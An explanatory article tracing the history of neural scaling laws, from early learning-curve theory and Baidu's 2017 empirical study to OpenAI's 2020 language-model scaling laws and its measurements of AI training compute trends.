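# From Baidu's learning curves to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models

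## What a scaling law is and what the 2020 paper reported

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, and the compute (total arithmetic) used to train it. Researchers get these formulas by fitting curves to measurements, and use them mostly to extrapolate. A laboratory trains a series of small, cheap networks, fits a curve to the results, and uses it to predict the performance of a far more expensive network. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI's engineers predicted GPT-4's final error with high accuracy from training runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute.

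The best-known scaling laws for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 paper by ten researchers at OpenAI (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They reported that a model's error falls along smooth power laws as its size, training data and training compute grow. The first caveat they listed was that they had no theory to explain why.

### Predicting the next token

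A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Some models predict whole words and others predict single letters. OpenAI's models predict tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A common word is usually one token and a rare word is several, so the text Kaplan and colleagues used averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

The model computes its probabilities from its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The largest model in the 2020 study had about 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all the models were Transformers, the network design that most language models use, and each could use up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text.

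To score a model, researchers run it on text kept out of its training and look up, at each position, the probability p that it gave to the token that came next. The surprise at that token is −ln p, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A token given a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has 4.6. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the right token. No model can reach zero, because human writing is not fully predictable, and the part of the loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible error.

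Training starts from random parameters and improves them in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of text and calculates the loss on it and the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient from one batch is only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked out how this noise affects the benefit of larger batches. While batches are small, doubling their size makes each step almost twice as useful, so training finishes in about half the steps for the same total computation. Once batches are large, any two give nearly the same gradient, so the extra computation from doubling their size is wasted. The change happens near what they called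 the critical batch size.

Most runs in the 2020 study used batches of about half a million tokens and lasted 250,000 steps, so a full run processed about 131 billion tokens. The dataset had only about 23 billion, so the run went over the same text more than five times. Repeated passes don't increase the dataset size D, but they do increase compute, which is roughly six operations per parameter per token processed. On that schedule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or 14 petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day.

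### Why a power law is a straight line

A power law has the form y = a·x^(−b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a − b·log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. So if both axes of a graph are logarithmic, with equal distances standing for equal multiplications, a power law plots as a straight line, and the exponent b is its steepness. The practical content is that multiplying x by some factor always multiplies y by the same fraction, wherever on the line one starts. The second doubling helps by the same percentage as the first, but it costs twice as much.

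Many curves look straight over a short range, and a small exponent makes them harder to tell apart because the loss changes so little. With the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for model size, a millionfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by a factor of less than three. They tried alternatives, including logarithms, and found that power laws fitted much better.

### The three laws

Kaplan and colleagues varied one input at a time and fitted a separate law to each. N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors), D is the dataset size in tokens, and C_min is an adjusted measure of compute:

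L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 parameters

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens

L(C_min) = (C_c / C_min)^0.050, with C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 PF-days

The exponents are more interesting than the constants N_c, D_c and C_c, which only set the height of each line. Each constant is the value at which its formula would give a loss of exactly 1 nat, and splitting the same text into different tokens would change all three. The constants are still needed to calculate a loss. For N = 1.5 billion, the first formula gives about 2.30 nats, and for half as many parameters it gives about 2.43. Any doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, 0.95.

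| Input | Exponent | Doubling it multiplies the loss by | Ten times as much multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, N | 0.076 | 0.95 | 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Data, D | 0.095 | 0.94 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C_min | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and is not a forecast, but it shows how slow these improvements are. The exponents are also not a sound basis for ranking the inputs. Compute is roughly model size times tokens processed, so a tenfold increase in compute is not enough to increase both tenfold, and one would expect compute to have a lower exponent.

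Each law holds only when the other inputs don't limit performance, a condition that is easy to forget when quoting the exponents. The researchers designed their experiments around it. For the law in N, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset, so that data would not run short, until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For the law in D, they trained one fairly large model, of about 700 million parameters, on subsets of the data and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text ceased to improve. Past that point a model overfits, meaning that it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on unseen text. If they had only enlarged the model and kept the data fixed, the gains would have shrunk and then stopped.

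The compute law has the most conditions. It assumes ample data, the best model size for each compute budget, and a batch size well below the critical size. The actual runs did not meet the last condition, since nearly all of them used the same batch size, so C_min is an estimate of the compute that would have been enough with small batches. The unadjusted measurements gave a slightly steeper line, with an exponent of 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues advised using the adjusted line for predictions.

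"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported that the shape of the network hardly mattered at a given N, changing the loss by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower ones. The paper used its laws together to recommend how to spend a fixed compute budget: train a very large model on relatively little data and stop early. Later researchers substantially corrected that advice.

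None of the three formulas has a floor, so the predicted loss approaches zero as N grows, which is impossible for real text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off, though they saw no sign of this at the upper end of their measurements. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models of images, video and mathematics problems, and OpenAI's engineers used that form for GPT-4. Adding a floor also changes the exponent, because the loss above the floor falls proportionally faster than the total loss. Exponents from the two kinds of fit therefore cannot be compared without adjustment.

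### Two meanings of "learning curve"

The sources use "learning curve" for two different graphs. In the older sense, the horizontal axis is the number of training examples. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari used the term this way in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks* (1992), and *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) opens with the same definition. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, also used it this way in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), a large study that is the nearest forerunner of OpenAI's. They added a footnote to distinguish this sense from the other, in which the horizontal axis is the number of training iterations. They called that second graph a training curve.

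Kaplan and colleagues mostly used "learning curve" to mean the second graph, which plots loss against training steps. Their law relating loss to D is a learning curve in Baidu's sense, but they did not call it one.

A single training run produces a whole training curve, but each point on a learning curve requires at least one complete run of its own, on a training set of the right size. At Baidu, each point usually took several runs because the researchers tried various model sizes and kept the best.

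Mixing them up can also lead to a bad comparison of exponents. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a power law to their training curves. Its exponent of 0.76 is much larger than the 0.095 for data (and easy to confuse with the 0.076 for model size), but it applies only to the part of the loss above the level that a model of that size would reach if training went on indefinitely. Training for ten times as many steps, after an adjustment for batch size, shrinks that excess to about a sixth but doesn't change the level itself, which depends on the model's size.

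### From learning theory to January 2020

- 1992: Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, derived how the error of an idealised learning machine should fall with the number of examples t. Depending on the machine and on the noise in its examples, the answer was 1/t, 1/t², 1/√t, or 1/t down to a constant floor.
- December 2014: Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory published a speech recogniser that it had trained on thousands of hours of recordings. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, expected it to keep improving with more computing power and more data.
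- December 2015: Baidu's second system, in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), came with a measurement. The share of words it got wrong fell as a power law, by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data.
- December 2017: Hestness and colleagues found power-law learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents well below those of the theory.
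- May 2018: OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) charted the compute behind well-known AI systems in petaflop/s-days and found that the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An addendum later took the chart back to 1959.
- December 2018: McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei published their theory of the critical batch size. In a companion post, OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), they presented it as a partial explanation of how training compute could keep growing so fast.
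- January 23, 2020: Kaplan and colleagues published the three laws.

By the end of 2019, Baidu had published its power law in the amount of data, four years earlier for speech recognition and two years earlier for language models. OpenAI had a unit for training compute, and three of the 2020 paper's ten authors had already written the theory behind its batch-size adjustment. Kaplan and colleagues described the Baidu work as perhaps the closest to their own.

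## How error falls with more data, from learning theory to Baidu's 2017 study

Of the three laws that Kaplan and colleagues published, the one for data has the longest history. Around 1990, physicists and mathematicians worked out in theory how fast a learning machine's error on unseen examples should fall as the number of training examples grows. They arrived at power laws, mostly with exponents of 0.5 or 1. Baidu's researchers measured the same relationship in large neural networks in 2017 and also found power laws, but with much smaller exponents, below 0.1 for language models. Halving the error takes twice as much data with an exponent of 1, four times as much with 0.5, and about 36,000 times as much with 0.066, Baidu's figure for models that predict words.

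### Where 0.5 and 1 come from

The exponent of 0.5 comes from averaging. Hestness and colleagues gave a short proof for a very simple learner, which estimates a fair coin's chance of landing heads as the fraction of heads in n flips. The random variations between flips mostly cancel. The variance of the number of heads grows in proportion to n, so the typical surplus or shortfall of heads grows only as √n. Dividing by n to get the fraction leaves an error that shrinks as 1/√n. The average error is close to 1/√(2πn), or 0.04 after 100 flips and 0.004 after 10,000.

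The same coin can give an exponent of 1 if the learner is scored by cross-entropy. The loss is lowest when the estimate is exactly right and curves upward around that point like the bottom of a bowl, so a small error δ adds an amount proportional to δ². Since the error shrinks as 1/√n, the added loss shrinks as 1/n.

It can also arise when the examples contain no noise. Suppose a machine must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example is a random number in that range, correctly labelled "above" or "below". After n examples, the cut-off must lie between two neighbouring numbers that are about 1/n apart. The machine doesn't need to average the examples, because a single one can permanently rule out part of the range.

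Amari and colleagues sorted cases like these into their four types. When the examples are noiseless and exactly one setting of the machine is correct, error falls as 1/t. When the examples are noisy, error falls as 1/√t if the machine is deterministic, and approaches a floor at a rate of 1/t if it is stochastic. The fastest rate, 1/t², applies when the examples are noiseless and a whole range of settings is correct. In the cut-off problem, this would happen if no example fell within a certain interval, so that any cut-off inside it worked equally well. Wrong settings would then make up about 1/t of those still consistent with the examples, and each would err on about 1/t of new cases, giving an average error of about 1/t².

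In *A universal theorem on learning curves*, Amari proved a more general result for noiseless machines that sort inputs into two classes. Their average predictive entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next answer is, falls as d/t, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and t is the number of training examples. The architecture affects this curve only through d. On logarithmic axes, a machine with more parameters therefore has a higher line with the same slope. Baidu's researchers later reported something similar for real networks.

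Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, reached similar results using methods from physics. They considered the distribution of networks that a partly random training process could produce, with a "temperature" that sets how random the process is. Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, found that the exponent can depend on the training method. An algorithm that directly minimised its mistakes approached the lowest possible error as t^(−2/3). An algorithm that first fitted a probability distribution approached it as 1/t, provided the true distribution was among those it could represent. Otherwise, its error approached a higher level as t^(−1/2).

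Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, checked Amari's 1/t prediction by training small networks on a CM5 supercomputer. Error fell as 1/t once the number of examples was large, and faster than that in the middle range. They already called such results "scaling laws".

Most of this theory concerns a model of fixed size trained on more and more examples. Hestness and colleagues noted that the mathematical bounds on error usually assume either that some setting of the model fits the data correctly or that there are far more examples than the model can absorb. Neither assumption is safe for a large network learning English. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues thought theory might explain what happens when data grows and model size stays fixed, but they called the data law for very large models "mysterious".

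### Early measurements

In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories put the theory to practical use. They wanted a network that could read handwritten digits, but had too many candidate designs to train each one on all 60,000 of their examples. In *Learning Curves*, they pointed out that training every design on a small sample and keeping the best can select the wrong one, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the design that does best with 10,000 examples is no longer the best with 15,000.

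Their remedy was to measure each design at several small sizes and extrapolate. With few examples, a network can fit nearly all of them, so its error on the training set starts low and rises as examples are added, while its error on unseen digits falls. They assumed that both errors approach the same floor a at the same rate. For l training examples,

test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

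The sum of the two errors is then 2a, a constant, and the difference is 2b/l^α, a pure power law. Both are straight lines when plotted against l on logarithmic axes. The floor a can be read from the line for the sum and the exponent α from the slope of the line for the difference, without training on the full dataset.

They tried this on a modified version of LeNet, a well-known digit-reading network. After training on 12,000 digits, the new version was clearly going to beat the old one, but they wanted to know by how much, because the full run would take three weeks. Extrapolating from three data points, they predicted that its error with the full dataset would be less than half the old network's. The result of the full run agreed well with the prediction. OpenAI later used extrapolation in much the same way for GPT-4, with compute in place of data.

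Most of Cortes and colleagues' results agreed with theoretical exponents between 0.5 and 1. They noticed that harder tasks, which had higher error floors, had smaller exponents, and none of the theories they knew of explained this pattern. They suspected it had to do with the limited number of inputs to their classifiers.

Banko and Brill (2001), at Microsoft, made the first measurements on very large amounts of text in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They wanted to improve a grammar checker, and before designing a better algorithm they tried giving existing ones far more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label examples by hand, since well-edited text already contains the right word. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem, and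 trained four simple learners on growing portions of it. All four were still improving when they reached the full billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better to spend money on text than on algorithms.

Banko and Brill called their curves "log-linear". They plotted accuracy on an ordinary scale against the logarithm of the number of words, so a straight line on their graph represents a logarithmic function, not a power law. Hestness and colleagues thought the same results looked like a power law in the error, and Kaplan and colleagues cited them as one. Between a million and a billion words, the error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% on "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% on "among" and "between". A power law through those endpoints would have an exponent of roughly 0.16 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, though two points cannot establish the shape of a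 curve. With an exponent of 0.5, the same thousandfold increase in data would have cut the error about thirtyfold.

Goodman (2001), also at Microsoft, measured the cross-entropy of language models at four training sizes, from 100,000 to 284 million words, in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*. These were n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word by counting how often it followed the previous few words in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues credited him, too, with an early power law in dataset size. He wanted to find out which improvements to n-gram models held up as the data grew, and several of them helped less. His best combination of improvements reduced cross-entropy by about 1 bit per word with 100,000 words of training text, but by about 0.76 bits with 284 million. Of two methods of smoothing (setting aside some probability for sequences missing from the training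 text), one was better with little data and the other with a lot.

Baidu's first published power law was for speech recognition. *Deep Speech 2* trained the same network, with 68 million parameters, on each of several random samples from nearly 12,000 hours of English recordings. The table gives the percentage of words the network got wrong on ordinary recordings and the exponent calculated from each pair of neighbouring rows.

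| Hours of speech | Words wrong | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 0.24 |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 0.22 |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 0.17 |

The last column would be constant under a true power law, but it falls steadily. The team summarized the results as a 40% reduction in error for each tenfold increase in data. That fits the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours but understates the step before it, which cut the error by more than half. A likely reason for the slowdown is that the network stayed the same size throughout. Hestness and colleagues later trained smaller versions of it. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of data, and one with 6 million at about 860. A network with 68 million could keep improving with much more data, but it too may have been running short of capacity on the largest dataset.

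The Deep Speech 2 team also doubted that hours were the best measure of data. They suspected that variety in speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much. They also suspected that error would fall faster when plotted against the number of speakers, but they had no labels to test these ideas.

In July 2017, a few months before Baidu's larger study, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues published *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained an image network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures from a Google dataset, then adapted it to finding objects in photographs. They reported that performance grew logarithmically with the number of pictures, a different curve from the one Baidu would report. Hestness and colleagues called this conclusion curious.

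The two readings are closer than they sound. For a small exponent b,

x^(−b) = e^(−b·ln x) ≈ 1 − b·ln x

so a shallow power law looks like a logarithm until x becomes very large. With an exponent of 0.1, thirty times as much data multiplies the error by 0.71 on the power law and by 0.66 on the logarithm. Four noisy points could hardly separate them. Sun and colleagues were also scoring success on a second task, where nobody had a particular reason to expect a power law. And a survey, *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), found that in this and similar studies the networks seemed too small for their datasets, which would flatten the curve. Training on the full 300 million pictures had already taken two months on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

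### What Baidu did in 2017

By then several groups had plotted error against data, each for a single application and often with a single model. Hestness and colleagues wanted to know whether a power law held across deep learning in general, and whether they could predict its exponent. They used about 50 years of GPU time and followed the same procedure for each application:

1. They chose a leading network design and a large dataset, and reproduced the published results.
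2. They shuffled the data, so that any portion would resemble the whole.
3. They cut it into portions, which they called shards, each about twice the size of the last. The sizes covered two to three orders of magnitude, for example from 0.1% of the data upward. One separate validation set served to score every model.
4. They generally removed regularization, the techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. Regularization can reduce a model's effective capacity, and they wanted to see how much capacity each shard needed.
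5. On the smallest shard, they tried many versions of the network, varying the number and width of its layers, and kept the one with the lowest validation error.
6. They used that size to guess a range of sizes for the next shard, searched again, and worked their way up. In most cases they also searched over batch size and learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters).
7. They fitted one curve to the best error on each shard and a separate one to the size of the model that achieved it, which in most applications grew more slowly than the data.

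Step 6 sets this study apart from the Deep Speech 2 experiment. A model of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, and its learning curve then levels off because of the model rather than the data. The Baidu team mostly avoided this by choosing the best model size for each shard.

The Baidu team showed the effect with German-to-English translation. For two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, the error followed a power law down to a floor, as theory had predicted. The exponents were 0.36 and 0.30, somewhat smaller than the expected 0.5. When the team instead took the best model for each subset of the training data, the power law continued for longer and its exponent dropped to about 0.128. Some of that drop comes from the fitting, because the two larger exponents describe only the error above a floor, while 0.128 describes the whole error.

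### The exponents for language

The language experiments gave the cleanest results. Hestness and colleagues tested word-prediction models on the Billion Word dataset, a standard benchmark, and limited the vocabulary to its 10,000 most frequent words. Transformers were only months old, so the team used two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. One was the LSTM, then the usual choice, with two or four layers. The other was the recurrent highway network, which updates its memory in several stages at each word. They trained both on portions of the dataset ranging from 0.1% to 40%.

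The cross-entropy fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.066, and the two designs had nearly the same exponent (the paper's summary table gives 0.070 for the highway network). Each doubling of the text reduced the cross-entropy by about 4.5%.

The team trained highway networks to predict one character at a time, using an alphabet of 98 symbols and shards containing 0.01% to 4% of the same dataset. The exponent was 0.094 when they trained with stochastic gradient descent and 0.095 with Adam.

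The other applications had steeper curves:

| Application | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
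| Image classification | Correct label not the first guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Image classification | Correct label not in the first five guesses | 0.488 | about 4 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. The two image rows come from the same networks trained on the same pictures, so the choice of measure alone can move an exponent from 0.31 to 0.49. It is therefore risky to conclude from the table that language is intrinsically that much harder to learn than speech. Still, a reasonable change of measure seems unlikely to bring an exponent of 0.066 near 0.5.

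The team expected a power law to hold only over the middle of a learning curve. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Image models did so until they had about 25 examples of each kind of object. With enough data, the error should level off at its irreducible part, which includes the effect of wrong labels. The team saw this leveling off in toy problems but not in any real application.

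On the larger shards, starting at 10% of the dataset for words and 2% for characters, the language models' error drifted above the line. The researchers took this as a sign of poor tuning and tried larger batches and higher learning rates, which closed much of the gap. The improved results are real measurements, and large models are harder to train well. But the researchers used the line to decide where to keep tuning, and they had less reason to look for better results where a point already lay on it. The straightness of the finished curve is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

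### Better designs moved the line without tilting it

Hestness and colleagues most stressed their finding that improvements to a network shifted its learning curve up or down but did not change its slope. Character models trained with Adam had about 5% lower loss than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, at every data size. Word models with four LSTM layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, again at every size. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 and a network with a quite different design had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296.

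Multiplying the loss by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so on logarithmic axes the new line runs parallel to the old one. A method that lowers the loss this way has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor. At an exponent of 0.095, a 5% lower loss is equivalent to having about 70% more text, whether one starts with a million characters or a billion. If this held generally, researchers could compare designs on small datasets, which takes less compute, and expect the ranking to hold on large ones. Hestness and colleagues proposed doing this but warned that the small dataset must be large enough to be on the straight part of the curve.

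The Bell Labs researchers, by contrast, had built their method out of concern that the ranking might change with more data, and Goodman had seen two smoothing methods swap places. A later review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), opens with a graph of two learning curves that cross. Baidu's evidence for parallel lines comes from a handful of comparisons, and those for language were all between recurrent networks. It shows that some quite different designs share a slope, but the team acknowledged that a better design could still have a steeper one. They had found nothing that changed the exponent, and they thought that changing it would bring immense gains in language.

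In their own results, one change did alter the slope for language. Switching from words to characters raised the exponent from 0.066 to 0.094 on the same text.

### How Baidu's exponents compare with OpenAI's

Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.095 for data, almost exactly Baidu's figure for characters and well above its figure for words. The close match is probably a coincidence. When they fitted model size and data together, their data exponent rose to 0.103, a larger change than the difference between 0.095 and Baidu's figure for characters.

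The first obstacle to a direct comparison is the unit of prediction. OpenAI's tokens fall between characters and whole words in length. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokenization to multiply the loss by a constant, which would leave the exponent unchanged. Baidu's results for words and characters suggest that the unit can also affect the exponent, though the experiments differed in other ways. The character models trained on shards a tenth of the size and saw at most 150 characters of preceding text. The word models treated every word outside the 10,000 most common as the same unknown symbol, so they never had to predict which rare word came next, which presumably takes a great deal of text to learn.

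The text was different too. OpenAI used web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, and its largest training set was many times bigger than Baidu's. If the loss has a floor, the curve bends as it gets closer to that floor, so two laboratories measuring the same curve over different ranges of dataset size would report different exponents.

Baidu and OpenAI also handled model size differently. Baidu searched for the best model size at each shard and removed regularization, while OpenAI used one large model for every dataset size and stopped each run early. Either approach should keep the model from being too small, but a large model stopped early may not reach the same loss as one of the ideal size. If that difference varied with the amount of data, it would change the slope.

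Given all this, we can learn very little from the second decimal place of these exponents. The more solid result is that recurrent networks and Transformers, predicting characters, words and word pieces in two collections of text, all had exponents between about 0.06 and 0.11.

### Compute as an obstacle and a planning tool

Baidu's researchers thought a good deal about compute, but mostly as something they lacked. Hestness and colleagues reported that in every application, a shortage of compute limited their use of the largest datasets, most often because the biggest models did not fit in a GPU's memory. Their longest training runs took six weeks. They knew that splitting a model or its data across several processors would help, but this would have required major changes to their software.

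The Baidu researchers also saw that their curves could be used for planning. Someone with a target error could estimate how much data it would take, then the model size suited to that much data, and from those two the computation. Hardware designers could do the same to predict what their customers would need and to judge whether a shortcut was worthwhile. Low-precision arithmetic, for instance, makes a model less accurate but faster to train, and if the speed allows a larger model and more data, the lost accuracy may be easy to recover. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), set target error rates for several applications and solved for the data needed to reach them. Language applications needed the most data because their exponents were the smallest.

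Throughout this work, researchers treated compute as a quantity to calculate afterward from data and model size. The 2017 study's graphs have training set size on the horizontal axis, and the team did not fit a law relating error to compute.

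## How training compute was measured and became an axis

Baidu's researchers calculated compute last, from the data and model size they needed, while OpenAI started with it. In May 2018, five months after the Baidu study, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute*, whose main chart plots the compute used to train well-known AI systems against their dates. The 2020 paper moved compute from the vertical axis to the horizontal axis and put loss on the vertical. To do this, the researchers needed a quick way to calculate compute from model size and a correction for batches that were too large.

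### Two ways to estimate compute

Amodei and Hernandez thought that AI progress depended on algorithms, data and compute, and that compute was by far the easiest to measure. They were more interested in the total number of operations used to train a single model than in the speed of one chip or the capacity of a data center, because they expected that total to be the best guide to how powerful the best models were.

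They estimated it in two ways. The first was to count operations. A network processes an example in a forward pass, which consists mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Each multiply-and-add is two operations. Training also requires a backward pass to calculate the gradient, at about twice the cost of the forward pass, so the total is three times the forward cost. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, performed 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds per image and went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

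0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

OpenAI gives this as 0.0054 PF-days. The second method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed they actually reach. AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 PF-days

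The utilization of 0.33 is an assumption. Amodei and Hernandez used it for most GPUs, on the strength of their own experience, and 0.17 for ordinary processors. For several systems they could apply both methods and compare the results, in PF-days:

| System | Counting operations | Chips × time × utilization |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images, 2012) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
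| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (Baidu's speech recogniser) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 22 | 31 |

The two methods never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4 here, which is within the factor of 2 to 3 that Amodei and Hernandez were aiming for. Some other estimates were much rougher. For one translation system, they knew only that the production version had used between 10 and 100 times as much computation as the version they could work from, so they multiplied the smaller figure by √(10 × 100), or about 32.

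OpenAI's "AI and Compute" compared the petaflop/s-day to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. It counted each addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its numerical precision.

### Fifteen systems and a doubling time

Amodei and Hernandez chose the chart's 15 systems because they were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. The best-fitting line showed compute doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the usual reading of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

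Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time over such a large range. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, so if the estimate at one end were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months. Later researchers found that the choice of systems affects it far more.

OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better chips but mostly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, and splitting a batch across more brought diminishing returns. After that, much larger batches and other new methods raised the number of chips researchers could use effectively.

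The chart plots training compute against date. It doesn't measure performance, and a common measure would have been hard to find, since the systems classified images, translated sentences and played games. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that within many domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but they offered no measurements of this. Their appendix shows how loosely compute and importance can be related. It lists influential results that needed little compute, including the original Transformer of June 2017, which used 0.089 PF-days, slightly less than VGG in 2014. AlphaGo Zero, published four months after the Transformer, used about 20,000 times as much compute, but Kaplan and colleagues went on to scale the Transformer.

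In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues added about ten older systems, such as LeNet-5, to the chart, extending it back to the perceptron of 1959. Until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. The compute estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They noticed that booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the compute used by learning systems, but their data excluded expert systems, which attracted much of the investment in those years.

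### How long the trend lasted

A trend this steep soon becomes unaffordable. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, tried to work out when. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which means a tenfold increase in just under a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (There is a small slip in his formula, which treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting it gives about 1.05 to 1.3 years and brings his limits a few months closer.)

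Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. If a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, the trend could last another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep it going for five or six years by spending $200 billion, which is 1% of GDP, the same share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper might add three or four years. Carey therefore estimated that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for five more years on existing technology, which Carey considered bold.

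The trend broke much sooner. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the increase would have been about 500-fold. Cost can't have been the obstacle, at least not in Carey's sense, because a run that large was still far below his limits.

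Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, going back to 1952, and found that training compute had doubled every 5.7 months for most models since 2010. They put a small group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in 2015, on a separate, slower trend. They chose this group by intuition, found a statistical criterion for it afterward, and weren't confident in the distinction. OpenAI's figure was about right for its own period, since 31 systems in the larger collection from those years give a doubling time of 3.7 months. That period was unusual, and AlphaGo Zero came near the end of it.

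Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, revisited the question with data up to May 2024. It found that AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master distorted the trend among the largest models, making growth look faster before them and slower after. Most of their compute went into simulating games for training data. Even with both models excluded, growth appeared to slow around 2018.

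| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | Older learning systems | 1959–2012 | about 2 years |
| OpenAI, original chart | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Most models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Models among the ten largest at release, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | about 5.8 months |

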